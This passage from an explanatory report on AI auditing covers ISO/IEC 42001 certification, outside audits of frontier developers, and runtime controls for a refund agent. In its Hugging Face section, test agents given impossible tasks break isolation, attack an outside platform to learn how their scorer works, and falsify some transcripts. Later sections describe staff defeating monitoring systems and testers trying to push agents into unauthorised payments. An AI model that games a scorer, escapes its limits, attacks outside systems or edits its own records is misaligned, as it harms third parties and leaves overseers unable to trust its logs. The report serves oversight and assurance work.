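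| Supplier checks | Reads the contract and latest review, then asks what staff did when the supplier last changed its model | The developer has terms and uses them. The supplier's model may still behave badly. |
| Training records | Matches them to the people who do the work and asks some of those people to explain a task | Staff attended. Their explanations say more about competence. |
| Incident files | Follows a report through to its cause, correction and later check | The developer learns from failures that it detects. A short file may mean few failures or poor detection. |
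| Management reviews | Picks a decision from the minutes and looks for the money or staff it needed | Senior managers received the information and acted on it. |
| Interviews | Puts the same question separately to an engineer and a manager, then asks for a record that supports the answer | Staff understand their powers and duties. An answer without a record is weak evidence. |

Records that staff produce during their work are usually stronger evidence than documents they write for the audit. A developer can easily write a policy requiring approval before release in the week before the auditors arrive, but would find it harder to produce two years of dated approvals that match the release system's log.

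The developer may also withhold some material. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether confidentiality will keep the auditors from seeing anything relevant, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. If the certifier cannot audit the management system adequately without that material, the audit must wait until it and the developer agree on access. A buyer could reasonably ask the developer what it withheld.

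### Following one risk to a working control

An auditor can connect these kinds of evidence by tracing a risk through the developer's records. Suppose the register contains the entry "A customer obtains many small refunds that nobody approves." The auditor could follow it in six steps.

1. **The register.** The auditor checks that the score follows from the developer's criteria, and notes who owns the risk.
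2. **The treatment plan and statement of applicability.** These should identify the control, which is the payment service's default cap of £150 per customer in 30 days.
3. **The release records.** The auditor looks for a test of the cap and an approval for version 4.2, and checks that both came before the release.
4. **The running service.** An engineer opens the current default settings while the auditor watches. If the screen shows £1,500, the control has failed, however good the paperwork is.
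5. **The monitoring records.** The auditor picks ten dates and asks which refunds the cap blocked on those days, who looked at them and what they did.
6. **A complaint, followed backwards.** The auditor chooses a retailer's complaint about repeated refunds and checks whether it reached the register and led anyone to reconsider the risk.

After the fourth step, the auditor cannot follow the cap any further without going outside the developer's management system. The retailer can change the cap in its own account, and the auditor needs the retailer's permission to look there. But the auditor can ask how the developer learns of such changes. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the developer's risk assessment to cover its connections with services and activities that are partly outside the scope, so it is not enough for the developer to answer that the changes are the customer's business.

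A successful trace shows that the cap exists, that someone is responsible for it and that staff responded to it on the sampled days. Only a test of the product can show whether a fraudster could get round the cap by opening four customer accounts.

### How few products the auditor may see

The length of an audit can limit how many products auditors trace risks through. Suppose the developer has 40 people in scope, several roles and all twelve products under one certificate. Sensiba's table gives 11.5 auditor days. If stage 1, meetings and report-writing take four days, and policies, training, internal audits and management reviews take another four, the auditors have 3.5 days left for individual products. At a little over a day each, they can trace risks through three of the twelve products.

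If one of the twelve products has no working controls and the auditors choose three at random, they have a 25 per cent chance of including it. Each surveillance audit would last about four days and might add one product. By the time the renewal audit is due, the auditors would have seen five of the twelve, and the chance would have risen to about 42 per cent. Checking every Annex A control doesn't change this, because auditors can do that by looking at only a few products.

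Auditors should choose products by risk rather than at random. An agent that pays out money should come before one that summarises meetings, so RefundDesk's chance of selection would be much higher than 25 per cent. But choosing by risk works only if the developer has described the risks properly, and the most dangerous product may be one that it has wrongly rated as harmless.

The developer may also know where the auditors will look. LRQA, another certification body, agrees with the client beforehand which parts of the business it will visit, according to its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. Certifiers can make short-notice or unannounced visits to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up a suspension, but these are not routine.

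NABCB's checklist requires auditors to tell the client that they worked from a sample and to repeat this in their report. The certificate need not list the products the auditors examined, so a buyer of RefundDesk should ask the developer for the part of the audit report that shows whether they examined that product.

### What a product test cannot show

A tester can learn a lot about how RefundDesk 4.2 behaves, but not who could have stopped its release. The standard's guidance suggests that a developer set release criteria, which can include test results and management approvals. The developer does not have to justify departing from that guidance, so the auditor needs to find out which release criteria, if any, this company set.

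The most useful record for an auditor is of a release that somebody stopped. The auditor can ask who objected, who wanted to go ahead, and how long the delay lasted. If the risk officer has approved forty releases in a row, the releases may all have been good, or the officer may have no real power to refuse. An interview can help distinguish these cases, especially if the auditor asks what would happen if the sales director had already promised the customer a date.

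The audit can also show how the developer changes its practice after an incident. Suppose RefundDesk once treated the caption on a customer's photograph as a manager's approval and paid the claim. The developer fixed the fault, and a new test confirms the fix. But the developer also sells an agent that changes delivery addresses and reads the same kind of photograph. The standard requires the developer to look for the cause and for similar problems elsewhere, so the auditor should ask whether anyone checked this second agent, which a tester given only RefundDesk would not know about.

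The audit can also show whether new products go through the same process, which matters to a buyer who expects to take later versions or other products from the same company. Auditors can test this by examining the newest product, since staff may have prepared the records for older ones specially for certification. They can also look for products that never entered the process. Bills from model providers, lists of software accounts that can make payments, and the sales catalogue are better places to start than the developer's AI register, which won't include an agent that staff forgot to register.

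### An ungoverned agent under a valid certificate

The main criticism of management-system certification is that a developer can hold a valid certificate while one of its agents runs without effective controls. The developer may have left the agent out of scope, or a team may have launched it after the last audit without telling anyone. The agent may also be in the register with a risk score that is far too low. Other industries have had the same problem. For example, the French company PIP had a certified quality system while it filled breast implants with unapproved silicone.

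Defenders of the standard can reply that it requires much more than policies. A certified developer must implement its chosen operational controls, monitor their effectiveness and consider corrective action if they do not achieve the intended results. It must also control planned changes and relevant products and services from suppliers. Annex A adds controls for monitoring the system in operation and for keeping event logs, at least while the system is in use. Under ISO/IEC 42006, one objective of the audit is to ensure that the developer has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for. A developer that had no controls on an agent inside the scope would therefore breach the standard, and an auditor who found this would have to record a nonconformity.

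This is a good answer to the charge that certification only checks paperwork, but it is much weaker as an assurance about any particular agent. That is partly because of sampling and partly because the standard does not set a maximum refund, an acceptable error rate or a minimum test. The developer chooses its own risk criteria and performance measures, and can exclude an Annex A control if it gives a justification.

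A developer might let its agent pay £5,000 without approval, document the risk, have a manager accept it and review the losses every month. An auditor could challenge a risk assessment that ignored obvious fraud. But if the assessment was competent and the developer tolerates large losses, the auditor might have no nonconformity to record, even though the retailer that bears the losses may not find them acceptable.

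The standard's definition of a control includes a note that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume. An auditor who finds the payment cap in the settings and in the monitoring records has good evidence that the developer manages it. A retailer that needs to know whether the cap holds under attack also needs a product test. ISO/IEC 42006 allows this combination, since a product certifier can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate within its own scheme to avoid repeating work.

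### Whether certification improves results

Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones gives a misleading estimate of certification's effect, because companies choose whether to seek it. Suppose careful developers each have two serious incidents a year and careless ones each have six, and only the careful ones apply. The certified group will have a third as many incidents per developer even if certification changed nothing. Researchers studying older management-system standards have tried to separate this selection effect from the effect of certification itself.

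*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but total injury costs did not. None of these outcomes shows whether the companies' products had fewer faults.

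*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a study of the environmental management standard ISO 14001, measured an outcome closer to a standard's purpose. Among more than 3,000 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others. The difference remained after adjustment for each facility's earlier emissions, compliance record and decision to seek certification.

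The most informative comparison is with OHSAS 18001, a former standard for occupational safety. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined certifiers' records with official American injury data. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses, and estimated that certification then reduced the number of cases by about 20 per cent.

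None of these studies assigned certification at random. Matching and statistical adjustment can account for differences that researchers can measure, such as size, industry and past injuries. They work less well when a new director who cares about safety applies for a certificate but would have reduced injuries anyway. Some of the 20 per cent may be due to such directors.

Selection has some value for buyers. If careful developers are more likely to apply, the certificate helps buyers identify them, whether or not the audit made them better. But this benefit shrinks once large customers demand a certificate from every supplier, because careless developers then apply too. Anyone planning to make certification compulsory therefore needs evidence that the process itself changes what companies do.

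The safety and environmental studies give moderate support for that, but the effects may not carry over to AI. Employers had to count injuries, and many facilities had to report emissions, so managers and researchers could see whether injuries and emissions fell. An AI developer may have no reliable count of wrongly paid refunds. ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in December 2023, so there has been little time to compare incidents before and after certification. Certifiers could make that comparison possible by asking applicants to count serious errors the same way for a year before the first audit and for as long as the certificate lasts.

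## Auditing frontier developers' safety practices

RefundDesk's developer rents its model from a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable models. Frontier developers can cause serious harm while they are still training a model, testing it or using it for their own work. At that stage there is no product to certify and no buyer to ask for a certificate, so outsiders who want to assess these risks have to assess the company.

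METR, a non-profit evaluator, argued in January 2025 that testing a model before release is not an adequate way to manage its risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI internally. It predicted that "rogue deployments", in which agents run outside their developer's control, could become substantially more robust within months. METR wants outsiders to assess internal AI use periodically at every developer.

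### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account.

On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the automated scorer worked, even though they recognised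 that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

No customer was using these agents, and at least one of the models was internal to OpenAI. METR, an outside evaluator, had already tested another, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release and published a summary on 26 June. But the conditions that made the attack possible were specific to OpenAI's experiment. The company ran thousands of agents at once, gave some of them tasks they could not complete, and relied on barriers that failed. An auditor would ask who had checked those barriers, how soon staff could see what the agents were doing, and who had the authority to stop the experiment.

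OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, so it was not that kind of audit. The scope left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. Readers can learn much from the investigation about why the agents attacked, but not whether OpenAI has fixed the underlying problems.

### The case for looking at the whole company

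*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and co-authors, 2026) proposes a fuller audit. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information.

Their case for an organisation-level perspective is that a model's risk depends on the model itself, the computers that hold it and the people who decide how to use it. A model that refuses dangerous requests can still be dangerous if a thief can copy it and remove the refusals. A developer might also put strong safeguards on the version it sells while its own engineers use a version with none. An auditor who examined only the product would miss both problems.

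The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). As the levels rise, auditors get more access and depend less on the developer's word. At AAL-1, they examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, they verify the developer's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

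A level indicates how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. If one developer gets a favourable report at AAL-1 and another gets a critical report at AAL-3, the second may well be safer, because its auditors had a much better chance of finding faults.

The levels differ in how an auditor would check, for example, a developer's claim that it isolates its test agents from one another. An auditor with little access could read the policy and interview the engineer responsible. With more access, the auditor could collect the network records and try to send a message between two agents. An auditor who had to allow for deception would also need some assurance that nobody had edited the records or set up a special environment for the visit.

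METR's work on the Hugging Face incident is hard to place on this scale because the investigators read unusually revealing material, including the agents' raw reasoning, but spent only six days on site and studied one incident. A level number alone wouldn't show this, so an audit report should also state the access, duration and scope separately.

### Four ways of bringing in outsiders

The Illinois law SB 315 is the only compulsory one of the four main arrangements for outside assessment. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028.

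The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with executives of six companies on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks for four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. (Alignment here means whether the model pursues the goals its developer intends.)
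2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer explicitly covers models that hack or access systems in unintended ways, so it would apply to an experiment like OpenAI's. But Trump called the accord only morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

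Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in the company's offices on its equipment. In November OpenAI followed with agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out the terms.

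| Arrangement | What outsiders assess | Criteria | Access and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Mainly the developer's own safety framework | The developer has a legal duty to undergo the audit |
| White House accord | Whether the developer's controls work | General aims, with no detailed standard | The developer arranges access; the auditor reports to a board committee |
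| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | METR's judgement and Anthropic's own thresholds | Six people have employee-like access; METR publishes, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever each assessor's agreed scope covers | Depends on the agreed scope | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

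An audit's scope deserves as much attention as the assessor's access. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An assessor embedded at a developer could have the same problem if the agreement excludes the team whose work matters most.

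### Auditing a company against its own promises

The Illinois law resembles those of California and New York, which require developers to write and publish safety frameworks. An audit against such a framework can establish whether the company keeps its promises, but the company can easily pass if those promises are weak. For example, almost any response would satisfy a promise to "take appropriate measures" when a model shows dangerous abilities. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness, because developers choose their own risk criteria.

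Even a precise commitment can be hard to audit. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the private version, the central estimate was just below 2 and was more likely too high than too low, but the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

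METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models had been low in July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on the models it expected to build, not on observations of current ones.

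The public report sounded definite, but access allowed METR to show that the evidence was much closer to the threshold than the report suggested. Neither METR's calculation nor a compliance audit, however, can establish whether two was the right threshold. A company at 1.97 is in practically the same position as one at 2.03, yet only the second has crossed it. An auditor who can criticise the framework as well as check compliance with it is therefore more useful to the public, though the company may be less keen to hire one.

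Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face incident, has a more basic objection to talk of auditing. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A developer can report good scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the model to do well on those tests.

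This objection is strongest against audits that would end in a simple pass or fail. An auditor can already check whether a company restricts access to its models, keeps records of incidents and gives someone the power to halt an experiment. But certifying that a company's models will not try to escape its control would require a science that doesn't yet exist. Scheme designers should keep the two kinds of claim separate, or the first will make the second seem more credible than it is.

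### Who counts as independent

The accord calls for an independent auditor but does not say what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. The accord also does not specify who is qualified to audit or how companies should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging, and agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks.

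Avani Desai has a commercial interest in the kind of accredited AI assurance she recommends, because she is the chief executive of Schellman, the AIUC-accredited auditing firm, which sells it. Minimum qualifications and accreditation would probably help established firms like hers against newer competitors. Still, her reading of the accord is correct, and some of the rules it lacks already exist elsewhere. For instance, the six companies could adopt ISO's ban on certifiers advising the clients they audit.

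Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its Hugging Face investigation, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to run its experiments. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, in which an auditor softens a report to keep a paying client. *Frontier AI Auditing* devotes an appendix to the risks of having the audited company pay and to the alternatives.

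Social ties can also create conflicts of interest. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some staff of AI labs. Gyges argues that many of these relationships would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company's books. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

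METR's funding could help with the second of these complaints. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months. The social ties are harder to remove, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them have worked or lived alongside developers' staff. Desai acknowledges a version of this problem when she writes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals may each lack skills the other group has. A team drawn from both groups could help. The accountants could apply their usual conflict-of-interest rules to the technical members and publish any exceptions.

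The complaint about authority is the most serious. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR's only recourse would then be publicity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place alongside a bank's employees, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors over a report it dislikes.

### Checking whether the record understates the risk

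In METR's October 2026 proposal for alignment assessments, the assessor first surveys the developer's record of misbehaviour by its models, then tests whether that record understates the risk. The method avoids part of Cotra's problem because it starts from what models have done and doesn't need an agreed measure of alignment.

The first step requires a good record of incidents. METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, The Decoder reports. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them. The investigators would ask what motives drove the misbehaviour and how the conditions of training and use produced them. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, METR found that many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to pass anyway. That explanation is much more useful than calling the agents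 malicious, because a developer can look for other tests that create the same pressure.

A short record, like a short incident file in a management-system audit, may reflect good behaviour or poor detection. The second step is meant to determine which.

One way to audit a developer's safety practices is to try to get past its monitoring. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned agents this way, and found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, with similar results. Neither exercise proves that a model has used such a weakness, but if testers can get past the monitors in three weeks, a clean record from those monitors is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

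Suppose a developer logs 40 serious incidents in a year of internal use. Assessors then stage another 50 without warning the monitoring team, which catches 30 of them. If the team catches real incidents at the same rate, the true number is about 67. It is probably higher, because a capable model acting to avoid detection may be harder to catch than a tester imitating one.

Agents may also tamper with the record. METR found that the Hugging Face agents extensively researched how to alter their own transcripts, wrongly believing that the scorer would read them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsification. An assessor who relies on a developer's logs is therefore assuming that the agents could not edit them. Even accurate logs will not reveal whether a model behaved better because it recognised a test.

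### The access an assessor needs

An assessor surveying a developer's record needs the incident log, the transcripts behind it and time with the staff who handled each case. Testing that record also requires running experiments on internal models, probing the monitoring systems and finding out what the developer rewarded in training. A buyer of a finished product could never expect most of this access, and auditors usually see far less when they certify a management system.

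Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) reaches a similar position from the claims that a developer would have to defend. Apollo evaluates models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend, and is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. It holds that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

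- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

An outsider who can only query the finished model can gather evidence on the second claim but very little on the others. The third claim also depends heavily on the fourth, because a developer with poor detection can say only that it never noticed an attempt. Apollo argues that evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify such claims. Apollo would benefit from that arrangement, but its argument holds regardless, since nobody can check what a model was rewarded for without information about its training.

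The Hugging Face investigation shows the value of persistence. OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. It invited them back for two days to answer questions and run more experiments, and then for another two after they noted in their second report that their data were incomplete. It gave them a fuller set of transcripts for the third visit. The investigators learned only then that they had misread a word in the agents' messages, mistaking an agent's name for a phase of the project. METR thought the wider data greatly strengthened its report.

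More access also creates more work. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Six people at Anthropic will face a similar problem every week. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

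### What the public gets to read

An assessor may see all the relevant evidence but be unable to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

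Anthropic's reason is plausible and would apply to almost any audit of a frontier company, because evidence about how fast a company's models are improving is also what its competitors would most like to have. But readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on METR's judgement, so doubts about METR's independence matter more. A second assessor with the same access could help by reading the redacted evidence and reporting whether it reached the same conclusion.

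The number of redactions is a poor guide to openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* with no redactions, but they worked on much weaker terms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and they saw only its internal risk report, which left them little to redact. A reader comparing the two reviews should consider the reviewers' access and right to publish before looking at the redactions.

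The need for developers' consent can also influence what assessors write. METR admits that, while working on the Hugging Face report, it knew its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says this affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its substantive claims. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but a company that can refuse future investigations has some influence over the current one, even without making threats.

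A developer under a legal duty like the one in Illinois cannot refuse an audit. The duty will not by itself determine how much the auditor sees, however. In 2028, a developer could comply with a narrow audit while giving the evaluators it invites far more access. Legislators who want the compulsory audit to be stronger than these invited evaluations would need to give auditors a legal right to access records, staff and internal models, and to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

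## Assessing a product's runtime controls

An assessor can test whether anything stops the RefundDesk agent from paying out too much, even though the retailer using it will never see inside the company that trained the underlying model. Runtime controls can act before, during or after an agent's action, and the timing determines how much of a loss they can still prevent. A spending limit blocks a refund before any money moves. A monitor and a stop function can interrupt a run of bad refunds. A log doesn't block bad refunds, but it helps staff trace and recover them the next day.

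For the refund agent, an assessor could examine these controls:

| Control | Claim to certify | Evidence of design | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** permissions and tool list | The agent can use only its three tools, and only on the logged-in customer's orders | Access settings in the payment and order systems | Request a fourth tool and another customer's order |
| **Before:** value and rate limits | Without approval, no refund exceeds £100 and no customer gets more than £150 in 30 days | The code and settings that count and refuse payments | Request amounts just below, at and above each limit, singly and in quick succession |
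| **Before:** human approval | A larger refund waits until a member of staff approves it | The approval screen and the list of approvers | Mix false claims with ordinary ones |
| **During:** monitoring | Staff receive an alert when the day's refunds reach £80,000 | The alert rule and the duty rota | Create the condition without warning staff, and time their response |
| **During:** stop function | Staff can halt payments within a stated time | A diagram of what the stop switches off | Use it at a busy hour and count later payments |
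| **After:** logs | An investigator can reconstruct any refund | The list of recorded fields and of people who can edit them | Look up a sample of real payments, and try to alter an entry |
| **After:** reversal | Staff can recover a wrong refund | The procedure and the card processor's terms | Reverse a set of test payments |
| **After:** incident response | Named staff contain a fault and tell the people affected | The plan, with deputies | Run an unannounced exercise |

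### Before a payment

Controls that act before a payment deserve most of the assessor's time, because no other kind can prevent the first loss. They often fail because they are written down but never enforced. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that when companies keep lists of approved tools only as static documents, agents go on finding and using tools nobody has reviewed. RefundDesk's developer could show an assessor the same list of three tools whether or not any software enforced it, so the tester has to request a fourth tool and see whether the software blocks it.

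An approved tool can also do damage if the agent gives it the wrong values. AWS treats the values a model generates for a tool as an attack surface, since they may contain hidden commands or the wrong type of data. They may also be incorrect amounts. For example, a £90 refund on a £12 order passes every limit in RefundDesk's scope statement, so the payment service should compare the refund with what the customer paid. An assessor can find this gap by reading the code that checks refunds, then confirm it with one test order.

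Another failure on AWS's list is treating a rate limit as a cost control rather than a safeguard. An agent stuck in a loop may then run long enough to affect other systems before staff respond. For example, a cap on how often the agent may call its model limits the retailer's computing bill, but it does not limit refunds if the agent can issue five after a single call.

Human approval can fail because approvers stop reading carefully or see too little of the evidence. RefundDesk sends staff about 4,000 claims a month, or roughly 130 a day, and someone who has just approved 129 genuine claims may not read the next one carefully. A tester could plant 20 false claims in a normal week and count how many the staff refuse. As few people as possible should know about the test, because approvers who expect it will read more carefully. The tester should also check whether the approval screen shows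 the customer's photograph and order. If it shows only the agent's summary of the claim, the approver is likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

### While the agent is running

Suppose a fault makes RefundDesk pay £100 on every request. At about 140 requests an hour, the total reaches the £80,000 alert after nearly six hours and the £100,000 cap about an hour and a half later. A duty manager who responds within ten minutes saves most of the last £20,000 but none of the first £80,000. An alert that compared each hour's refunds with the usual amount would give much earlier warning. The assessor therefore has to check both that the alert works and whether the refund total is the right thing for it to measure.

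AIUC's July 2026 submission to the FSB, *Response to Consultation*, recommends that monitoring cover the sequence and consequences of actions as well as final outputs. Twenty polite messages that each confirm a £90 refund look fine individually, so a monitor that reads only messages would miss the pattern. A monitor that adds up payments by delivery address might catch a fraudster who has opened several accounts.

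A stop function can fail by ending the agent's conversations while refunds already in the queue still go out. The agent may also restart automatically and retry everything that staff interrupted. Revoking the agent's permission to pay is usually safer than instructing it to stop, because revocation works even if the agent ignores instructions. After using the stop, the tester should restart the system and check that it pays no refund twice. The certified claim needs to include a time limit, such as "no payment leaves more than 60 seconds after the order to stop".

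### After a payment

To check whether RefundDesk's log is missing any refunds, testers should pick a sample of, say, 50 refunds from the card processor's statement and look for each one in the log. A sample taken from the log can't reveal missing refunds, because it contains only refunds that were logged.

Someone may also have changed the log. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own transcripts, so a tester should check that the refund agent's account cannot edit its records. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation introduced TRACE, an open standard for "hardware-attested" evidence, which is evidence authenticated by the computer's hardware (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). Such evidence can make tampering much harder to hide, but it can't show that a refund was justified.

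Tests of reversal tend to overstate how easily mistaken payments can be recovered. A tester using their own accounts will return the money at once, whereas a real customer may have spent it or may dispute the mistake. The retailer's recovery rate on past errors is better evidence, if it has recorded this. Incident plans also often look complete until a weekend exercise reveals that the only person authorised to suspend payments is away.

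### What AIUC-1 covers

AIUC-1, the private standard for agents, turns many of these controls into requirements. AIUC updates it every quarter, according to Sensiba, one of its accredited auditors, so a buyer should ask which release a certificate refers to. The release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC attached to its FSB submission, has 51 active requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
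|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Prevent the agent from acting beyond its authorised scope |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope replies |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Assign someone to approve each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

For each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a developer should have and usually some optional ones. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by ElevenLabs, a certified maker of voice agents, explains that the controls depend on what the agent can do. An agent that only answers questions, for example, would not need a cap on payments. At least five requirements are themselves optional, including three in the Safety domain on monitoring and human oversight.

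### Who does what

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Once the developer has settled which agent to submit, there are four stages:

1. AIUC compares the developer's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC works with the developer to close the gaps, which can include updating policies and changing the technical implementation.
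3. AIUC tests the agent against realistic attacks, looking for problems such as invented answers, data leaks and unsafe tool calls.
4. An auditor accredited by AIUC examines the evidence and determines whether the agent conforms.

AIUC then reviews the assessment materials and issues the certificate. Sensiba says the auditor must examine production code, configuration and logs, which are much closer to the running product than what most management-system audits examine.

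An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months. To keep it, the developer must have the agent tested at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which sells a certified customer-service agent. A developer that edits its agent's instructions every week will make about a dozen edits between quarterly tests. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

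### Testing the refund agent's tool calls

The Reliability requirements that apply most directly to RefundDesk are D003, which requires safeguards against unsafe tool calls, and D004, which requires outside experts to test tool calls. AIUC uses the example of an unauthorised refund to show how the two work together.

For D003, RefundDesk's developer would supply three kinds of evidence. The first (D003.1) is the configuration that restricts the agent to its three tools and checks the details of each request. The second (D003.2) is the refund limits, which the developer can show in the payment service's settings. The third (D003.3) is the record of tool calls, including those the service refused. The developer can also submit its process for approving larger refunds (D003.4), but AIUC treats human approval as a supplement.

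D004 requires testing at least every three months, according to *Third-party testing of tool calls*, myctrl.tools' online copy of the requirement. Testers try to make the agent perform unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and take decisions outside its intended scope. For RefundDesk, they might claim refunds on other people's orders, ask for payment to a new card, or send many small claims in a short time.

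Suppose the testers and the developer agree on an acceptance criterion beforehand: no payment may exceed the agent's limits, and every refused request must appear in the log. The testers make 300 attempts. In 40 of them, the agent requests a payment it is not allowed to make. The payment service refuses 36 of these requests and logs them correctly, but the other four go through.

All four have the same cause. When the payment service is slow to reply, the agent resends its request. The service pays both times but counts only one payment towards the customer's limit, so a customer can receive two £90 refunds, £180 in total, without anyone's approval. RefundDesk has failed the criterion, and the fault is in ordinary payment software rather than the model.

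The report should give both the 40, which shows how easily testers could push the model into asking for something it shouldn't, and the four, which shows how often the controls then failed. A developer that published only the four would hide how heavily the product depends on its payment service, which matters to any retailer planning to connect the agent to a different payment service.

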